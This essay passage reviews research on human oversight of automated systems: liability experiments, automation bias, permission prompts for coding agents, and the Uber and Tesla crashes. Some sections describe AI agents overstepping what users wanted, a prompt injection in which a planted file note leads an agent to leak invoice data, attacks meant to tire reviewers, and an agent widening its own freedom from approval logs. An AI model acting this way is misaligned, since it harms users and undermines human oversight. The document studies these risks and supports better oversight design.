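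Mock-juror experiments come closer to a professional overseer's position. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one with 1,334 adults in NEJM AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes its two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read either that an AI system had also missed the problem or that it had detected it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

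In 2026 the same group varied the radiologist's routine. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a paper in *Nature Health*, reports on 282 people who read about a missed brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the radiologist ultimately saw no bleed, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

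| What mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **2025 study** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, error rate disclosed | about 33% |
| AI flagged it | 73% |
| **2026 study** | |
| AI flagged it, one reading afterwards | 75% (106 of 142) |
| AI flagged it, readings before and afterwards | 53% (74 of 140) |

The radiologist missed a brain bleed in every version of the case, yet the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist ranged from a third to three quarters. In the 2026 study, having the radiologist read the scan a second time lowered that share by 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even though the radiologist had then missed the bleed twice.

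The error rates also mattered. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the 2025 study used a false omission rate of 1% and a false discovery rate of 50%. The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI calls clear that do contain the abnormality. When so few cleared scans contain the abnormality, jurors may see one the AI missed as unusually hard. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that turn out to be clear. A high rate gives jurors a reason to think that a sensible radiologist might overrule a flag. Bernstein's own explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic until they hear that it makes mistakes.

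Neither change made the radiologist in the story better at finding bleeds. A hospital controls the reading routine, and lawyers decide whether to present the error rates, often using the developer's figures. These parties can therefore influence how much blame an overseer gets. This is close to what Lima and colleagues feared, except that the influence doesn't come through explanations, and the overseer benefited in both experiments.

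Some of this shift in blame may be proper. Negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, and a radiologist who forms an independent view before looking at the AI's answer has arguably taken more. Overruling a flag is also more reasonable if half of all flags are false alarms. But a record of two readings does not show how carefully the radiologist did the first one. And a 50% chance of a brain bleed is still a strong reason to look again before giving a blood-thinning drug, so jurors may be too forgiving when they hear the false-alarm rate.

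The 2026 experiment does not show whether the benefit came from reading the scan twice or from reading it before seeing the AI's result. It also didn't examine why jurors reacted as they did, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. It is also unclear whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to coverage in AJMC (2026), a managed care journal.

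### The safety of agreeing with the AI

Experiments on treatment decisions also suggest that people judge overseers more harshly for overruling an AI. A 2021 study of 2,000 American adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found that giving standard care and following the AI's advice each reduced a doctor's apparent liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople.

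In the scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a 1-to-7 scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
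|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Overruled | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Overruled | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

(The paper prints the 6.1 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's agreement. American adults rated either dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. The average gain was about 0.5 among German doctors and about 0.2 among German adults. These effects are modest, and every group's average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Giving the standard dose against the AI's advice did not look significantly worse than following its advice to give a non-standard one, so doctors seem to keep some freedom when the AI departs from normal practice.

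Still, in both lines of research, overseers have a reason to agree with the system. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warned in Penn State Health News that radiologists may find it too risky to disagree, and that patients then face unnecessary tests and worry. A radiologist who accepts every flag for legal safety catches none of the system's false alarms. Blame could therefore lower the rate at which overseers catch the system's errors, even though it is supposed to protect that rate.

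Radiologists in practice may resist this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, only 3.1% said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 18.5% found false alarms acceptably rare. Mock jurors seem to view the AI's flags very differently. A radiologist who has learned to discount the AI after hundreds of false alarms may later face jurors who have heard about only one correct alarm.

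### From a vignette to a verdict

Each of these experiments asked people to react individually to a short written story. A real jury hears witnesses and experts from each side, sees the scan and then deliberates. Information about error rates might matter much less in a trial, where the radiologist's lawyer could present the false alarms and the patient's lawyer could dispute them. It could also matter more if an expert explained it at length.

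The percentages also measure individual answers, not jury verdicts. Suppose a jury of twelve people, drawn at random from the same pool, always followed its initial majority. If 75% of the pool sided against the radiologist, about 94% of juries would start with a majority against. If 53% did, about 47% of juries would start with a majority against, and another 22% would start evenly split. So the second reading could affect verdicts more than individual answers. But deliberation could also shrink the effect, and many courts require more than a bare majority.

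Readers of the stories are also given facts that may be uncertain in real cases. They know that there was a bleed, and Tacconelli and colleagues told their readers to assume that the treatment had caused the harm. In practice, the parties may fight mainly over causation. Tacconelli and colleagues also note that liability risk depends on how often harm occurs, which their design could not measure. If following an AI prevents or causes enough injuries, that could easily affect liability risk more than a half-point difference in how reasonable a doctor looks.

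Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Vignette experiments may still be informative about these claims, since lawyers negotiate partly on what they expect a jury to do. Only verdicts can show what courts decide, and too few have involved medical AI to replace these experiments.

### Passing the decision to somebody else

In all the experiments so far, the participants' judgements had no consequences. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame with money and tested whether people hand over decisions to escape it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with no AI involved. The first player could split 20 points equally, giving everyone five, or unfairly, giving the first and second players nine each and the other two one each. The first player could also let the second player choose the split. One of the two players who stood to lose could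 then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds and moved most of it to the second player. First players seem to have expected this. When punishment was possible, 56% of them delegated and 17% chose the unfair split themselves, compared with 17% and 66% when it was impossible. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, but punishers did not start punishing it more.

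Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts punishment better than outcomes or intentions do. Each person's share is the amount by which their action raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total rise. Before anyone moved in the experiment, the probability of an unfair split was about 39%. The first player's decision to delegate raised it only to 40%, and the second player's choice then raised it to 100%. The measure therefore gives the first player (40 − 39) / (100 − 39), or about 2% of the responsibility, and the second player the rest. The first player actually received about a quarter of the punishment, more than the measure would suggest.

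The same measure applies to the invented example of an overseer who catches 20 of a system's 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The probability of harm is 3% at the start, 60% once the system makes an error, and 100% once the overseer misses it. If the error counts as the developer's action, the developer's share of the responsibility is 57/97, or 59%, and the overseer's is 41%. But someone who assumes that overseers catch nearly every error will see the miss as decisive and give the overseer almost all the responsibility. Jurors who know nothing about typical detection rates may well reason this way.

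Many overseers lack the full information and free choice that the second player in Zurich had, but they may still be blamed. In a later, similar experiment, punishers shifted blame onto an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. This resembles a moral crumple zone, and handing over the decision was enough to create it.

Delegating to chance protects people from punishment less than delegating to another person. When first players could hand the decision to a die instead of a person, they lost 2.98 points if the die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 if they picked it themselves. Machines might offer more protection than dice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) found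 that people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice seemed more responsible than those who did so on a human's, and were punished the same amount. The results may differ because someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, as an overseer does.

Attempts to shift blame can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* (2018), either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. Recipients of an unfair division punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced it. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers gave practical reasons, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to dodge blame. A hospital that blames the doctor who signed off could provoke the same reaction, at least from people who notice that it is shifting blame.

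## Why people who approve a machine's work miss its errors

Jurors who think any careful overseer would have caught an error may be expecting too much. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), writing about machines that ran chemical plants and aircraft, pointed out that a company automates a process because a machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how a person could know which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

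That claim is too strong for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as following a highlighted path through a maze. But it fits fairly well when a doctor has one minute to check a risk score that a system computed from thousands of other patients' records.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the readings, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge doubted that this worked, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can likewise tick a box labelled "I have reviewed this recommendation" without noticing what the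 recommendation says.

The half-hour limit applies to people watching a still display, so it does not carry over directly to a doctor who gets a new recommendation every few minutes. Automation complacency is a more likely problem for that doctor. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

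Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a drug interaction that the system failed to flag, and an error of commission by prescribing a wrong dose because the system recommended it. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and teams are prone to it too. If so, a notice telling doctors not to rely too heavily on the system will not help much.

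Automation bias can make people perform worse than they would alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Their decisions were right 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% when they saw wrong AI predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered only to 55%, and false negatives increased. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points.

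### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

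Adding people did not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues combined the answers of seven students by majority vote, and the vote missed slightly more cancerous cells than a typical student did. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common, and here that answer was wrong. Two overseers who could each stop a decision would do better, but only if the second did not simply trust the first.

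Looking for a machine's mistakes differs from looking for cancerous cells, but the mistakes can be much rarer than one in ten, and they become rarer as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying a very accurate system can therefore become more expensive. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

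Checking a machine's work saves less as its errors become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a missed error costs £10,000, and a doctor who checks a wrong recommendation catches the error 40% of the time. Each check then saves 0.05 × 0.4 × £10,000 = £200 on average. If only 0.1% of the recommendations are wrong, each check saves £4, which is probably less than the doctor's time costs. A doctor who stops checking when errors are this rare may be using the time sensibly, but the hospital may still be counting on the doctor to catch them.

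The total number of harmful approvals can rise even when review becomes more accurate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Losing the skill to check

An operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to do its job. Bainbridge pointed out that people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they are out of practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

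Some evidence from medicine suggests that people who work with AI may get worse at finding problems without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of cases before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

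Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes much the same for people who supervise AI agents, and also suggests rotating them between tasks. Some operators may welcome manual control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

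### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to require the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, the default for most subscribers.

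Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

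| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But testers who rushed would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more careless people.

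The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. The classifier may do worse on less obvious dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic employees had refused some of those actions when the agent proposed them, so people do catch some of them in real work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

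People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% fits the research on rare targets, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Add $12 travel insurance", while a programmer may have to work out what a line of code does.

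Prompts about code are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

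Attackers could exploit these habits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Why approval rates reveal so little

In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure doesn't show whether they were paying attention, though a company might cite the other 3% as proof that they were, and a critic might cite the 97% to argue the opposite.

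Suppose an agent produces 10,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous. The table compares three overseers who each approve 97% of the prompts and reject the other 300, but catch different numbers of dangerous ones. The middle column uses the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| | Catches none | Catches 13.6% | Catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections in the log | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Dangerous commands stopped | 0 | 1.4 | 10 |
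| Safe commands rejected | 300 | 298.6 | 290 |
| False rejection rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

All three overseers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and another stops none. The third, with a detection rate of 13.6%, would stop only one or two of the ten dangerous commands. Reviewing a sample of approvals afterwards would not help much. If an auditor who never made a mistake checked 100 of the third overseer's approved commands at random, the chance of finding a dangerous one would be only about one in twelve. Nobody can measure the detection rate without knowing which commands were dangerous.

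Officials in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). This widely cited figure has the same problem, because that much agreement would be appropriate if nearly all the estimates were sound. A better reason for concern is that only 18% of the prisoners the system classed as high-risk went on to reoffend, which the officials probably did not know.

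Approval records can also mislead software that learns from them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. An agent that treats past approvals as evidence of what its user prefers could give itself more freedom because the user was tired.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals had this problem before AI agents existed. Prescribing software interrupts doctors when an order looks unsafe, for example because two drugs interact, and doctors can usually override the alert. The software is checking the doctor, but the doctor still has to decide whether the software is right. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

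Like approval rates, these figures do not show how many real dangers doctors missed. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode every clinically insignificant alert and no others would have had an override rate of 92%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become automatic and extend to useful alerts. In a British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who got more than 20 alerts in a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10.

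Fear of lawsuits may help keep useless alerts switched on. In *Health Affairs* in 2011, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues argued that software vendors restrict changes to alerts because they fear liability if a removed warning could have prevented an injury. Product sellers over-warn for the same reason. Because an overridden alert also leaves a record that the doctor was warned, it can protect the vendor even when it makes doctors less attentive. Kesselheim and colleagues thought the fear was exaggerated and that vendors could remove weak alerts with little legal risk. They still wanted regulation and consensus lists of the most important warnings, which would make removal safer.

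Hospitals have had some success with more selective alerts. The centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system to show 75% fewer, and doctors became more willing to accept those that remained. Another hospital sorted its alerts into three levels. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the software intercepted 96.9% of inappropriate prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% with warnings and 0.99% with reminders. The reminders were therefore a poor safeguard, but the levels also covered different kinds of mistake, so the wording and force of the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

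### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Plans come up less often and cover more, so users have more reason to read them. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, not because they found an error.

Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In another of Yan's conditions, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who reviewed all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" and then approved the action when the prompt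 appeared. They felt as much in control as everyone else. The task took about 11 minutes, though, so fewer prompts may matter more in a long session.

Changing what the prompt contains has shown larger effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

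In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The last kind contained the same facts as the full log but stated the consequence directly, for example "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The results can be restated as detection and false rejection rates.

| Prompt | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | Median time |
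|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

People caught more of the unsafe requests with each addition to the prompt. They also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ rose), so they weren't just getting warier. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The extra gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. People also took about twice as long on the better prompts as on the short one. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so such prompts are practical only in small numbers.

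### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may only adjust it slightly instead of forming an independent view. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases, and the AI contradicted the evidence in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half judged afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging.

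In radiology, this order also seems to make mock jurors more lenient towards a doctor who misses something.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) took independence further with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, and the overall gain was 4.45 percentage points.

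But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who got the AI's advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people given its advice directly too often ignored it when it was right. On these figures, the advantage disappears if accepting a wrong AI answer does about three times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The ratio could easily be higher in a hospital that employs overseers to prevent rare, serious harm.

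### Planted errors and accountability

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Unlike an approval log, this measures the detection rate directly. If a hospital planted 100 errors and its doctors caught 14, it could estimate that they catch between 9% and 22% of errors of that kind. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the estimate would be too high.

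Planted cases can also change how people work. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One image in three was a test with a known answer, and users got feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test images also showed cancerous cells, users missed more than a third of the cancerous cases in the other images. Raising the share in the test images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

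Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Errors planted to test overseers carry some of the same risk, although software can remove them before they do harm. Overseers who know about the tests may also learn to recognise the planted errors and stop looking for others.

In some experiments, making people accountable for their accuracy has also reduced automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing overseers who don't benefit when the output is approved. With coding agents, the overseer usually does benefit, because the programmer who approves each command is also waiting for the work to be finished.

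## Human supervisors in deployed systems

After a real accident, investigators and courts have to work out what the overseer knew and how long they had, whereas researchers running an experiment set these conditions themselves. Four questions make the cases easier to compare: what information the overseer had, whether they had the time and means to check, whether they could refuse, and who bore the consequences.

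The operators in Elish's two main cases had poor information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on the level in a tank that stayed full, concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who had no way to refuse it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and it started again each time a pilot lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea a little over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News coverage focused much more on the serious mistakes of the operators and pilots than on the plant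 managers, who had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, or on Airbus, which knew about the icing problem but had not yet replaced the sensors on that plane.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the last few seconds from cameras and software logs. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

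| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, then classes her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

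Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to act. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it would only reduce the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, far too late for Vasquez to act on it.

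The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with both systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

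Vasquez knew the system could fail. Her three-week training covered its limitations and included practice with pedestrian dummies, and Uber banned phones at the wheel. But she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, but on either account she was not watching the road. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to avoid her.

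The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not taken effective steps against it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let the company run more cars. Supervisors could watch recordings of the operators but rarely did. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so Uber had evidence that operators were getting distracted.

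Vasquez could brake at any moment, but Uber chose the crew size and disabled Volvo's safety systems. When Uber resumed testing, it restored the second operator, left those systems on and installed a camera that sends an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. Its engineers also solved the radar problem. These precautions were therefore feasible, at least at the much lower speeds of the resumed tests.

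Elish recounts that, within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. A year later the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019), which took over the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that, with only one person in the car, a crash "was not a question of if but when", and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

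Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She had clear information, a clear view and working brakes, so some blame was fair. But Uber's choices made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, and she alone was convicted over the crash.

### Tesla's "fully attentive driver"

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and matches the car's speed to traffic, but the driver has to supervise it. The company's website describes it as "intended for use with a fully attentive driver" whose hands are on the wheel, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The owner's manual and an on-screen message give similar instructions, as the legal-education site Quimbee notes. In 2019, Tesla's cars also checked for the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*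 describes how drivers tricked this check. Even when the check worked, it could not detect whether drivers were looking at the road.

Tesla's marketing gave a different impression. In a 2016 promotional video, which later turned out to be staged, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This implies that the person is there to be held responsible and has no errors to catch.

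In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore faces a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family (Fortune, 2025).

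The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to monitor the driver's attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. These are design changes, like the safety devices in Leslie Uloth's case against the makers of the rubbish truck. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's advertising encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot.

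Tesla has a serious defence. McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, although the two sides disputed whether automatic emergency braking was still active, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla denied its technology had anything to do with the crash and said it expected drivers to follow its warnings and the traffic laws.

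Business groups supporting Tesla set out the argument more fully in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time. They argue that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that are not there and cause rear-end collisions, and that drivers do not need a warning that looking away from the road is dangerous. They also say that if manufacturers risk huge damages awards for adding a safety feature, they may leave it out, which could lead to deaths.

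The point about the accelerator is strong, because a car that overrides its driver's foot creates new dangers. The argument about the state of technology is weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, though such systems were still rare. The argument about obvious risk leaves part of the complaint unanswered. Everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous in an ordinary car, but a driver could reasonably be unsure how much of that danger Autopilot removes, especially after seeing Tesla's advertising. The brief also praises Tesla's "extensive warnings" while citing an article on why warning labels may be pointless.

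In a separate case about its advertising for "Full Self-Driving", a more advanced system, Tesla takes a different view of what customers read. The company argues that there is no proof that every buyer in the class action saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. This is a normal objection to a class action, but if a court cannot assume that buyers read a company's promises, it should not assume that they read its warnings either.

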